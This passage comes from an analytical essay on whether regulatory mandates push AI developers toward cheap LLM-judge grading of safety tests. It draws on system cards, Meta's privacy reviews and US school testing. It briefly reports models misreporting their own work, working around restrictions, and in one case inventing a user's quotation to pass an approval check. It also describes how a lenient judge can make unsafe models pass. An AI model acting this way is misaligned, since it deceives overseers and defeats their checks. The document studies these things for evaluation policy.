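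By this measure, 34 expert labels give as good an estimate as a million labels from the judge. To cover all 31 risks, the developer needs about 1,050 expert labels, which cost $52,700 at $50 each. The judge's 31,000 labels cost $310 at one cent each. The developer would pay 170 times as much for experts and get estimates that are about as good. It would also have only about 1,050 graded answers to show the regulator instead of 31,000, so the cheaper programme would look far more thorough to a regulator that counts answers.

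Neither programme is very good. A sample of 34 answers has a 17% chance of containing no unsafe ones, in which case the experts would report a rate of zero. Ten times as many labels would cut the typical error to about 1.2 points but cost $527,000. Repeating even the smaller expert programme in 20 languages would cost over $1 million. The developer can also use a small expert sample to correct the judge's score.

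### Why a developer might prefer a lenient judge

The judge in the example makes the model look worse than it is, which gives the developer a reason to replace it. If the new judge had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%, the measured unsafe rate would be 3.45%, which is below the true rate.

| | Original judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
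| Reported rate when the true rate is 5% | 8.75% | 3.45% |
| Agreement with experts | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Reported rate when the true rate is 20% | 20% | 10.8% |

If the developer may release the model only when its measured unsafe rate is below 4%, the model fails under the original judge and passes under the lenient one, although it should fail because its true rate is 5%. The developer could still defend the lenient judge in good faith, since it agrees with experts more often, has a higher kappa and gives an estimate closer to the true rate. But it misses half of the unsafe answers, so it understates the unsafe rate by more as the model gets worse. At a true rate of 20%, the original judge's estimate happens to be exactly right, while the lenient judge's estimate is little more than half the true rate.

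A team could end up with a lenient judge without meaning to. An engineer has to look at each flagged answer and will complain if it turns out to be harmless. Nobody complains about the unsafe answers that the judge passed unless someone regrades a sample of the passed answers. A team that keeps adjusting its judge in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient.

Developers have plenty of room to choose how to word an automated judge's instructions, and the wording can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it grade the same answers each time. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while the share for GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points. Across all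 models, the wording mattered far more for copyright (about 40 points) than for chemical and biological risks (about 4 points), though even 4 points could decide whether a model meets a 4% limit. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was right.

A developer can also change the rubric. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judge models changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts when given a more lenient rubric, almost always from unsafe to safe. Judges should follow the rubric, but this means that whoever writes it largely decides the result. The result also depends on the judge model. In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro much more lenient than the clinicians and GPT-5 much harsher.

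Automated judges don't have to be biased in either direction, though. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes one that graded answers to patients' questions about surgery using the same explicit categories as physicians. It agreed with them 93.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.852) and rated the system's overall performance similarly. A developer that wants a neutral judge can probably build one for a well-defined task, so its incentive to do so matters a good deal.

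### How cheap grading could raise validity

Cheap grading can make a whole testing programme more informative even if each grade is somewhat worse. If the model gives unsafe answers 40% of the time on a risk that nobody has tested, the rate measured with the original judge from the example would be 35%. That is five points too low, but it stands out from the 8.75% measured for the other risks, so experts would know where to look next. Even with the lenient judge, the measured rate would be 20.6%. A developer that spent its whole budget on expert grading of a few familiar risks would miss the problem.

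*IndicSafe* (2026) is a real example of this kind of breadth. It tested models in South Asian languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Eighteen bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers, a 5% sample, so the full set was about 60,000. At the $9.17 per answer paid to clinicians in Rwanda, grading them all by hand would have cost about $550,000. Without an automated judge, the researchers would most likely have tested fewer languages or models.

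Automation can also free experts for the work that most needs them. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians decide which key facts a medical summary must contain, and a panel of language models votes on whether each fact is there. The panel can then check new summaries of the same records after every update to the system. Experts can also concentrate on difficult cases. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites research on software engineering in which language models could replace 9–33% of manual labelling without a statistically significant change in agreement, if the models' confidence determined which items they handled. That is a useful reduction, but people would still do most of the labelling.

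In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a broader version of this argument. They expect AI systems to do a growing share of compliance work, including running safety evaluations and writing the reports that regulators require. Demonstrating a given level of safety would then cost less, so regulation would burden developers less, especially small ones.

They also propose an *automatability trigger*, which would delay a rule until the tools it needs are ready. Their sample law restricts the export of models that would make an untrained person much more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. It would take effect only after the government had found an automated tool that could identify which models the law covers. The tool's false positive and false negative rates would have to be at most 1% each, and it could cost at most $10,000 per model.

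This proposal introduces the mandate after accurate automation exists, whereas the worry about substitution is that developers will automate badly to meet a mandate that comes first. But the phrase "any given level of safety" assumes the point in dispute. If automated grading is cheap because it is less accurate, the developer spends less but also gets less safety. The sample law deals with this by limiting the error rates, but officials would struggle to verify them. To be 95% confident that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, they would have to see it recognise about 300 in a row, and there may well be far fewer than 300 such models.

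O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that some compliance work needs people, and that a trigger might delay a law until after the danger has arrived. Their claim, which they describe as "fairly modest", is that AI progress will reduce compliance costs in some cases.

### When a mandate would lead to better grading

O’Keefe and Frazier put the cost of training a model at the size threshold used in California's law at roughly $100 million in 2023. Next to that, $52,700 for expert labels is tiny. Large developers probably care less about saving on grading than about getting a result that lets them release the model. A developer who thinks only about money will choose good grading when

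$$qF + H > k + s$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the regulator detects poor grading and $F$ is the penalty. $H$ is the extra cost the developer can expect from lawsuits and lost trust if it grades poorly. On the other side, $k$ is the money that poor grading saves, and $s$ is the value of the benefits a flattering result brings, such as an earlier release.

Suppose the penalty is $15 million, ignoring $H$ for now. If the only benefit of poor grading is the $52,390 saved in the worked example, a 0.35% risk of detection is enough to deter it. But if a lenient judge also brings forward a release by a month, and that month is worth $10 million, the risk has to be 67%. Rules that make expert grading cheaper would do little in the second case, because almost all of the benefit comes from the earlier release.

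Audits increase $q$, and they need not cost much. An auditor could take 50 answers that experts have labelled unsafe and mix them in with the others the judge is grading. The original judge in the example would flag about 40 of them and the lenient one about 25, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At $50 per label, the expert work would cost $2,500.

Unpredictable audits would help. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) treats oversight as a game in which a defender with limited resources commits to a policy of checks and an attacker then responds. It argues for random or varied checks, because an attacker can exploit a fixed pattern. The attackers in the paper are people who corrupt the feedback used to train models, but a developer that knew which tests the regulator would check could likewise save its experts for those.

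Liability increases $H$. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contractors who own their equipment have a reason to look after it, so a client can reward them strongly for output without much risk that they will wear it out. Similarly, a developer that has to pay for the harm its models cause would lose money by grading them badly, so a coverage quota would do less damage. Lawmakers could weaken this effect if, as O'Keefe and Frazier suggest they might, they treated the proper use of an approved compliance tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. Their proposal would deny this protection to firms that manipulate the tool or give it misleading information. Even so, honest developers would have little reason to look for a more accurate tool, so the accuracy of their grading would depend heavily on which tool the regulator approved.

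The effect of reputation depends on what customers and outside researchers can see. If they can see a judge's error rates, a careless developer loses their trust, which adds to $H$. If they see only the reported unsafe rates, the developer with the most lenient judge looks the safest, and reputation adds to $s$ instead.

A regulator could also measure and reward accuracy directly, for example by counting a test only if the judge reaches a certain sensitivity on answers chosen by an outsider. Checking a judge takes expert labels, but not a huge number. Unell and colleagues developed a method for choosing which answers experts should label, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels on average than random selection for the same precision. In one medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50 and saved about $1,042. But the method estimates how closely a judge's scores track human scores, and a judge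 can track them closely while still being consistently too lenient.

If regulators can't measure grading quality, the multitask model suggests two other remedies. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, developers could run the large automated tests while independent experts, paid a fixed fee, grade a smaller set. The employer can also restrict what the worker may do, and China's minimum of human grading is one such restriction.

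## What developers' safety reports show

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which reports the model's safety tests and results. If mandates push developers towards cheap automated grading, experts should do less of the grading in cards published since August 2025, when the EU's duties began, than in earlier ones. Recent cards contain a lot of automated grading, but experts still assess some of the most serious risks, and Anthropic gives technical rather than legal reasons for changing its tests.

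### Who grades what at Anthropic

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, on 1 September 2026, a month after EU enforcement began. People grade some of the tests it reports, language models grade others, and some have an answer key.

| Evaluation | Who wrote the tests | Who or what graded | Comparison with people |
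|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons scenarios | Experts, working with the model | The same experts, on fixed scales | Anthropic plots each expert's rating |
| Crop-disease planning exercise | Anthropic with Frontier Design Group | Independent experts in the field | Specialists compared with generalists |
| Virology questions with images | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Multiple-choice key | Experts averaged 22.1% |
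| Evading DNA screening | SecureBio | Automatic scoring on five criteria | Anthropic doubts that the scores predict real success |
| Single harmful requests | Not stated | Not stated | No agreement figure |
| Long harmful conversations | Policy experts wrote the persona and tactics; Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the messages | Not stated; a separate rubric for each risk | Policy experts read transcripts; no agreement figure |
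| Political even-handedness | Anthropic (open source) | A Claude model | No agreement figure |

The automated tests are much bigger than the expert ones. The even-handedness test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, while the crop-disease exercise had five teams. But counting repeated runs can make a test's coverage look broader than it is. Anthropic reports 1,220 runs of a test of harmful and legitimate coding requests, which has 122 prompts, each run ten times.

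Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points. This kind of margin normally doesn't account for grader bias. If a grader caught every harmful answer but also flagged 2% of the harmless ones, a model with a true rate of 96.6% would score 94.67%. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, so grader bias could explain part of the difference.

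Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the request and then add practical details intended to reduce harm. Anthropic grades such answers strictly to catch more kinds of failure, though it says many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use. It also tightened its rubric for influence operations, where partial help now counts as harmful. Both choices make the model's scores look worse, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than a flattering score.

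Another Anthropic measure errs towards undercounting. During training, an automated classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. Anthropic designed it to catch only clear-cut cases, and it flagged 0.18% of episodes on a set of tasks shared with earlier models. If it catches half of the lies and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 0.36%. Comparisons between models are still useful if the classifier misses the same share of lies for each model, but a model that lied more subtly would look more honest than it is.

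Expert readers also found problems that a percentage would not show. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Policy experts noticed it sometimes implied that self-harm was an effective way to cope, even while discouraging it. Before launch, Anthropic changed the system prompt on its consumer website to address this.

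### Where experts still do the grading

In Anthropic's weapons tests, specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence use the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. They rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert), and each plan's feasibility from 0 to 3.

The biologists gave Anthropic's model a median of 2 for its help. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert (3 on the scale), but a third chemist gave it 0. With so few raters, choosing different chemists could change the result a great deal. The experts also helped produce the scenarios they rate, so a low score may partly reflect how well they used the model.

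The crop-disease exercise used independent graders. Five teams of biologists and language-model specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered plant pathogen. Two teams included plant-disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others. Anthropic concludes that generalists with the model largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is plausible, but five teams are too few to rule out a substantial difference.

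Anthropic ran a larger exercise for its next Fable model, with two scenarios and 16 participants in each, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the model's system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). The crop-disease exercise, about two months earlier, had nine participants, seven of whom said the task would have been impossible without the model they used. Graders estimated that the new plans would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

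If developers were replacing experts to save money, we would expect the reverse. They probably keep the experts partly because expert findings affect which safeguards a model needs, and a mistake could be catastrophic. But expert grades alone don't determine the safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that "a bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," and that it is unclear what score would have put the model over Anthropic's next biological threshold.

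Anthropic also plans to retire one of its automated biology tests because it is increasingly concerned that good scores do not mean the model's designs are biologically viable. The DNA screening test asks a model to design fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that synthesise DNA. Anthropic says the scoring can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a working virus.

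Even when a test has an answer key, scores can depend on the setup. When Anthropic updated the virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The test used no judge model, so better grading would not have prevented the reversal. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter for its conclusions about risk, and all the scores are far above the experts' 0.221.

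#### When Anthropic can skip the expensive tests

An *uplift trial* compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with and without a model's help. Anthropic says it may skip these trials for models that "do not push the frontier," because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

This policy could apply to many releases. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and its card for Claude Opus 5 says that model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. As with the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice, the risk is that cheap tests miss a new ability and the trial that might have revealed it never takes place.

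### An audit run by language models

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit looks for dishonesty, cooperation with misuse and other bad behaviour across many kinds of situations. It relies on models much more than the weapons tests do, but people still write the scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 descriptions written by people.

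A description might put the target model in charge of a company's accounts and have it discover a fraud. A second model, the investigator, then acts out the situation by setting the system prompt, writing the user's messages and inventing the results of any tools the target calls. It can also write the beginning of the target's answer and let the target continue, or rewind the conversation and try another approach. Afterwards, a separate judge model scores the target on about 30 aspects of its behaviour.

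Invented tool results can be unrealistic. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests for Claude Mythos Preview (announced in April 2026), reports that Anthropic added real computer tools, including a graphical desktop, in an isolated environment. This improves the scenarios but not necessarily the grading. To validate the judge, people would have to score a sample of the same sessions.

If people replaced the judge entirely and needed 30 minutes to read and score each session, 2,300 sessions would take 1,150 hours, or about 29 working weeks for one person. A large developer could staff that for an occasional release. But it would need more people to play the investigator, and it would have to repeat the work to compare several models or versions of one model.

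Such an audit is hard to call a substitute for expert work unless experts previously did something similar. It may mainly add tests that nobody would otherwise run. It could still reduce expert work indirectly if managers came to see it as sufficient.

Even 2,300 sessions can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{2300} \approx 0.21$$

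or about 21%. The scenarios try to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in the audit should be higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic also uses automated monitoring of its employees' sessions with the model, which can cover far more cases. This monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case it invented a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval. A small team of experts reading a random sample would probably have missed that.

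Anthropic's staff also discovered through manual review that some computer-use tasks in training had rewarded destructive actions. Some tasks showed a login screen without giving the model a password, which encouraged it to guess one. Anthropic says model-based classifiers often could not determine whether an action in such a complex environment should count as cheating. After a fuller audit, it temporarily removed about half of these environments from future training.

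Anthropic also had a model, Claude Mythos 5, review its account of the tests by comparing a draft of the alignment chapter with internal discussions. The review found no material misrepresentation, but it did find that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some known gaps, such as "thin scenario coverage" for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. The review shows that an automated check can produce useful criticism, although Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided to publish the result.

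### Comparing 2025 with 2026

To see whether grading changed after the EU's duties began in August 2025, a researcher would need the same information about each test from before and after that date. The published record does not provide this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers' practices for models released in 2025 with the Code of Practice. The comparisons cover outside evaluators and elicitation but do not systematically record who graded the answers.

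The comparison does describe some human grading at Google DeepMind. Outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates the EU duties, using methods ranging from exploratory probing to automated tests. DeepMind's experts then reviewed the model's outputs and rated how severe the harms were.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and independent external testing, both of which the Code requires. Its title also resembles that of the Code's chapter on safety and security. The law has quite possibly influenced how Google organises its reports, but this is not evidence that Google has changed its graders.

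OpenAI had nine named outside organisations test GPT-5 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of them, SecureBio, combined fixed questions and agent tasks with manual attempts to misuse the model. A year later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to make models misbehave. People were therefore still supplying test material after the EU duties began, which is evidence against a complete move to synthetic tests. However, a model could still have graded every answer.

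Anthropic says it engages outside evaluators as part of its compliance framework, which covers the EU Code and California's law. This is the clearest link between the law and Anthropic's choice of method, and here a legal duty appears to support human involvement. Most of Anthropic's evaluations still take place in-house.

Anthropic gives technical reasons for changing particular tests. It replaced its influence-operations test to cover a wider range of behaviour, ran a cybersecurity test more times to reduce random error, and is retiring the DNA test because of doubts about its validity. It does not say in any of these explanations that a legal duty led it to replace expert graders. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because a developer that had lowered the quality of its evaluations to comply would have little reason to announce it.

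### How much time testers get

The Financial Times reported on o3. The Future of Life Institute also reports how long outside evaluators had access before release to Gemini 2.5 Pro and several models newer than o3, based partly on developers' survey answers. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI.

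The longest time an outside evaluator had was less than the Code's 20 business days (four calendar weeks) at OpenAI and more than that at xAI. At Google DeepMind, it may have been more or less. Other evaluators may have had less time. The figures also leave out the developers' own testing, which may have taken longer, so they don't show that any developer broke the Code.

Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before release. In a week, evaluators can run many automated tests, but they would struggle to recruit experts, train them on a rubric and resolve their disagreements.

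Frequent releases add to the pressure to automate grading. In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Its next release followed on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The average gap between releases was 31 days, and three of the five gaps were shorter than four weeks. Teams can test several models at once, so these gaps don't show how long testing lasted. But an expert panel that took a month to convene would often be working on more than one model at a time.

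Corrections soon after publication are a weaker sign of haste. Anthropic changed its card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, partly to remove a quotation that came from a different model. It also corrected the Fable 5 card two days after publication, and the corrections included figures that had the wrong model's name. These errors don't show that the tests were poor, and a developer that publishes corrections may be more careful than one that doesn't.

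### What developers leave out

The Future of Life Institute entered "Not Mentioned" for outside evaluation at Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, three of the eight developers. For elicitation, it found nothing from those three or from xAI and Z.ai. These entries measure disclosure rather than testing, because a developer may do work that it doesn't describe. For example, xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests but didn't name the testers.

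The fuller reports have gaps too. OpenAI said it used specially trained versions of GPT-5, extra software and adapted prompts where relevant, but did not say which evaluations used which techniques. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

Who decides what gets published also varies. OpenAI has the final say on which parts of an outside evaluator's report go into its system card, although the evaluator METR published its full report on GPT-5. Anthropic says it could not fully describe two incidents that outside partners had observed because it needed a third party's approval. A developer may therefore be unable to publish all the evidence even if it wants to.

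Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added details about which of its alignment tests it had built after training. These details bear on whether good scores carry over to new situations. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The most useful details missing from reports of automated grading are often the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Anthropic's even-handedness test is open source, so outsiders can run the grader and compare its grades with people's. They can't do this for a test that uses a private set of harmful requests and an unnamed grader.

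### Other reasons for automated grading to grow

If a complete set of system cards showed that automated grading increased after August 2025, better judge models could be the reason, since developers have more reason to automate once a judge can follow a complicated rubric. Anthropic now uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating in training, and has switched to a newer model as the grader in one of its cybersecurity tests. If better judges are the cause, automated grading should spread soon after they appear, including in tests of ordinary abilities that no safety law covers.

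Developers that release models more often would have more reason to use tests that are cheap to repeat. If this explains the growth of automated grading, that growth should be fastest at the developers that release the most models, whether or not a mandate applies to them. Competition could have a similar effect, but the growth should then follow rivals' launches more closely than legal deadlines.

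Developers have another reason to automate grading when they test agents, because an agent's work takes much longer to read than a chat answer. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an automated attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, and software then checks whether the attack achieved its goal. If longer transcripts are the reason for automation, automated grading should spread mainly in tests of agents, while human grading of short answers stays about the same.

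Comparing regulated and unregulated models from one developer would help to separate these causes from a mandate. The models would share much of the same staff, budget and competitive pressure. Suppose the share of tests graded by experts fell from 40% to 20% for models that the EU rules cover, and from 40% to 25% for smaller models that they don't. The estimated effect of the mandate would be

$$(20 - 40) - (25 - 40) = -5$$

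percentage points, not the full drop of 20. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law, which a researcher could check by looking at several earlier releases.

Developers reuse tests across models, which makes this comparison difficult. Anthropic, for example, ran largely the same set of agent safety tests on its recent models. A developer that automated a test for its largest model because of a mandate would probably use the automated version on its smaller models too. Grading would then change in both groups, and the comparison would understate the mandate's effect.

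A researcher could instead compare risks within a single model. The Code's four named risks include weapons but not political even-handedness. In the Fable 5.1 tests, experts rated the weapons scenarios and a Claude model graded even-handedness. If legal coverage were the main reason to automate, one would expect the reverse. But weapons are also far more dangerous, which gives a developer a separate reason to use experts. Anthropic relies heavily on automated tests for loss of control, another risk the Code names. For cybersecurity, it uses both automated attackers and people, including an outside team that spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards.

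Any comparison should include the amount of expert work as well as its share of the total. If a developer keeps ten expert-graded tests but increases its automated tests from ten to 40, the expert share falls from 50% to 20% even though the developer has replaced no experts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Researchers could track graders in the same way, but developers would need to name the grader of every test and report the hours experts spent.

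## Earlier cases: Meta's privacy reviews and school testing

The EU's duties on AI developers are recent, and system cards leave out too much to show whether those duties changed how developers grade their tests. Older mandates have a longer record. Meta has had to check its products for privacy risks since 2012, and American states have had to test far more pupils since a 2001 federal law. In both cases, machines now do some of the judging people used to do.

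### Meta's risk reviews

In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Facebook, now Meta, over its handling of personal data. The settlement order required a privacy programme covering current and future products (FTC, 2024). The FTC later accused the company of breaking that order. Facebook paid $5 billion, and a stricter order took effect in 2020. Meta must now review each new or modified product, service or practice, document the review and share it with an independent assessor, according to an FTC summary. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify that the company complies. Services that pose a "material risk" to privacy need a more thorough review, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2019).

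This duty is mainly about coverage. Every change to a product can add a review, so the work grows as the company speeds up.

Until recently, people did almost all of these reviews, and a feature could not reach users before risk assessors had approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms before launch that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and product teams decide when to request it. Meta was also considering automated reviews for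 AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Meta says this account is misleading. It told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," that people would still handle "novel and complex issues," and that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said in a discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance, such as how a new product must delete data, and software applies them. If the software flags a problem, or the rules don't cover an issue, a person takes over.

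In October 2025 Meta reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams. Radical Compliance's blog post *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* summarizes Business Insider's account of a memo by Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products. Protti wrote that a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes," so Meta needed fewer roles in some areas. The affected teams seem to have been those responsible for complying with the FTC's order. The post notes that the quoted parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and that Meta may simply have tidied up a disorderly process.

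Most of the evidence on quality is opinion. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most engineers and product managers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch, which puts them in much the same position as the teacher in the multitask model. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable to automation, which she thought could reduce duplicated work if people kept a check on it.

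Neither the news reports nor the quoted parts of the memo give an error rate for either method. The human reviews weren't flawless. The FTC alleged that between December 2017 and July 2019, coding errors in the Messenger Kids app let children join group chats and video calls with contacts their parents hadn't approved. The 2012 order was already in force, although even a careful design review could have missed a coding error.

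Meta's audits could show whether the new process works, but much depends on how many projects they cover. Suppose software makes the decisions on 9,000 projects in a year and wrongly approves 20 with serious risks. An audit of 300 randomly chosen projects would have only a 49% chance of including any of the 20. An audit that concentrated on the riskier kinds of product would be more likely to find one.

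The FTC imposed the duty 13 years before the reported automation and issued its stricter order five years before, so the mandate alone can't explain the change. Language models had improved in the meantime, and Allyn and Bond also describe a long effort to use AI to move faster amid competition from TikTok, OpenAI and others. However, one reason Sherman gave fits the hypothesis rather well. Meta wanted to extend its reviews beyond privacy to AI governance, youth protection and security, and later to accessibility and intellectual property. Automation let it cover more subjects without adding reviewers at the same rate. Much of that expansion was probably Meta's own choice, since the FTC's order concerns privacy.

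Meta's software sorts projects, while an automated judge grades a model's answers, so the software's nearest parallel in AI testing is the exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. Under that exemption, scores on cheap benchmarks help determine whether outside evaluators test a model at all. Sorting errors can stay hidden for a long time because nobody looks closely at the cases that the cheap check has cleared.

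### Multiple choice under No Child Left Behind

American schools provide a better test of cause and effect, because the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 raised the number of tests each state had to give from six to 17 by a fixed date. States had to test reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school, and science at three stages. They also had to release the results before the next school year. The tests had to be valid and reliable and measure higher-order thinking.

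Congress asked its audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), what this would cost. GAO's *Title I* (2003) gives three estimates for 2002 to 2008, which differ mainly in how states would grade the tests. The last column compares each total with the law's $2.34 billion benchmark for federal funding.

| Type of test in every state | Developing the tests | Giving, scoring and reporting them | Total | Share covered by benchmark funding |
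|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice only | $0.67 billion | $1.23 billion | $1.90 billion | 123% |
| The mix that states reported | $0.71 billion | $3.24 billion | $3.94 billion | 59% |
| Multiple choice plus some open-ended questions | $0.72 billion | $4.59 billion | $5.31 billion | 44% |

Writing the questions costs about the same in all three cases. North Carolina, which used only multiple choice, spent about 60 cents to score each test by machine, while Massachusetts spent about $7 on tests with many open-ended questions. GAO based its projections on unaudited figures from seven states, and the Department of Education raised concerns about GAO's method. Even so, errors seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

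Each state received $3 million in federal funding plus an amount based on its number of school-age children, regardless of the type of question its tests used. GAO estimated that the benchmark funding would cover 151% of Alabama's costs if the state used only multiple choice, but 62% if it added open-ended questions. A state that wanted better tests therefore had to pay for much of the improvement itself.

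Connecticut objected to this. Hundreds of trained evaluators there spent about a month scoring written answers. According to Education Week (2005), federal officials suggested that the state could meet the law with multiple-choice tests instead. Betty Sternberg, the state's education commissioner, said this would mean "dumbing down our tests." The state's attorney general promised to sue over what he called an unfunded mandate.

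#### What the states did

GAO's *No Child Left Behind Act* (2009) surveyed the states several years later and found that cost and deadlines had influenced their choice of questions. Officials said they chose multiple-choice questions because machines could score them cheaply and on time. South Dakota, for example, considered open-ended questions but decided it could not return the results by the deadline.

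The shift was smaller than these explanations might suggest. Of the 47 states that answered the question, ten had increased their use of multiple choice in reading since 2002 and four had reduced it; in mathematics, 11 had increased it and four had reduced it. About two-thirds of the states reported no change, and many had relied heavily on multiple choice before the law. Spending also exceeded the cheapest projection. The Congressional Research Service's *State Assessments Required by the No Child Left Behind Act* cites estimates of $500 million to $900 million a year, whereas using only multiple choice would have cost about $270 million a year on GAO's figures. Tests for pupils with disabilities, which GAO's projection left out, account for some of the difference, but many states evidently paid for more than the minimum.

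Maryland changed the most. Before the law, its test consisted entirely of open-ended questions. The state then switched to mostly multiple choice, and its technical advisers told GAO that the reason was pressure to return results quickly. But the old tests, unlike the new ones, didn't produce scores for individual pupils, so parents couldn't learn how their own children were doing. GAO had described this serious limitation in 2003.

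These accounts are the most direct evidence from the older cases that a mandate can push people towards cheaper grading. Officials named the law's deadline as a cause, and GAO had no obvious reason to favour that explanation. But the law applied to every state, so there are no unaffected states for comparison. The evidence also concerns answer keys, which are much simpler than automated judges.

#### What happened to quality

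All four states that GAO visited left some material out of their tests. South Dakota had reading standards that multiple choice couldn't test, so it labelled them "for instructional purposes only" and dropped them from the test. In Maryland, reviewers placed 94% of the 36 questions on one high-school mathematics test in the two lowest of four difficulty levels, which cover recall and fairly routine skills. They reviewed no earlier test for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much the switch contributed. But the machines presumably scored all 36 questions correctly, so more accurate grading would not have made the test more demanding.

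Open-ended questions don't always test deeper understanding. GAO describes a project in which pupils organised a collection of insects for display, a task that was supposed to reveal complex thinking. High scorers knew no more about insects' features or scientific classification than low scorers. An expert panel also reported in 2008 that multiple-choice and open-ended questions did not measure different aspects of mathematical ability. The loss from using multiple-choice questions was probably greatest for skills such as planning an experiment, which a pupil can't demonstrate by choosing from a list.

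The law required tests to be valid, but this did not prevent the narrowing. Outside experts reviewed each state's evidence, but the Department of Education did not examine the tests themselves, and officials said few of its staff had the expertise to do so. Thirteen of 48 states had nobody on their testing staff with a doctorate in a measurement field. South Dakota, one of the states GAO visited, had no such specialist and carried out nine of 33 recommended quality checks, while Texas had several and carried out 31. The EU's AI Office also relies mostly on evidence from the organisations it regulates, but it has the power to test a model itself.

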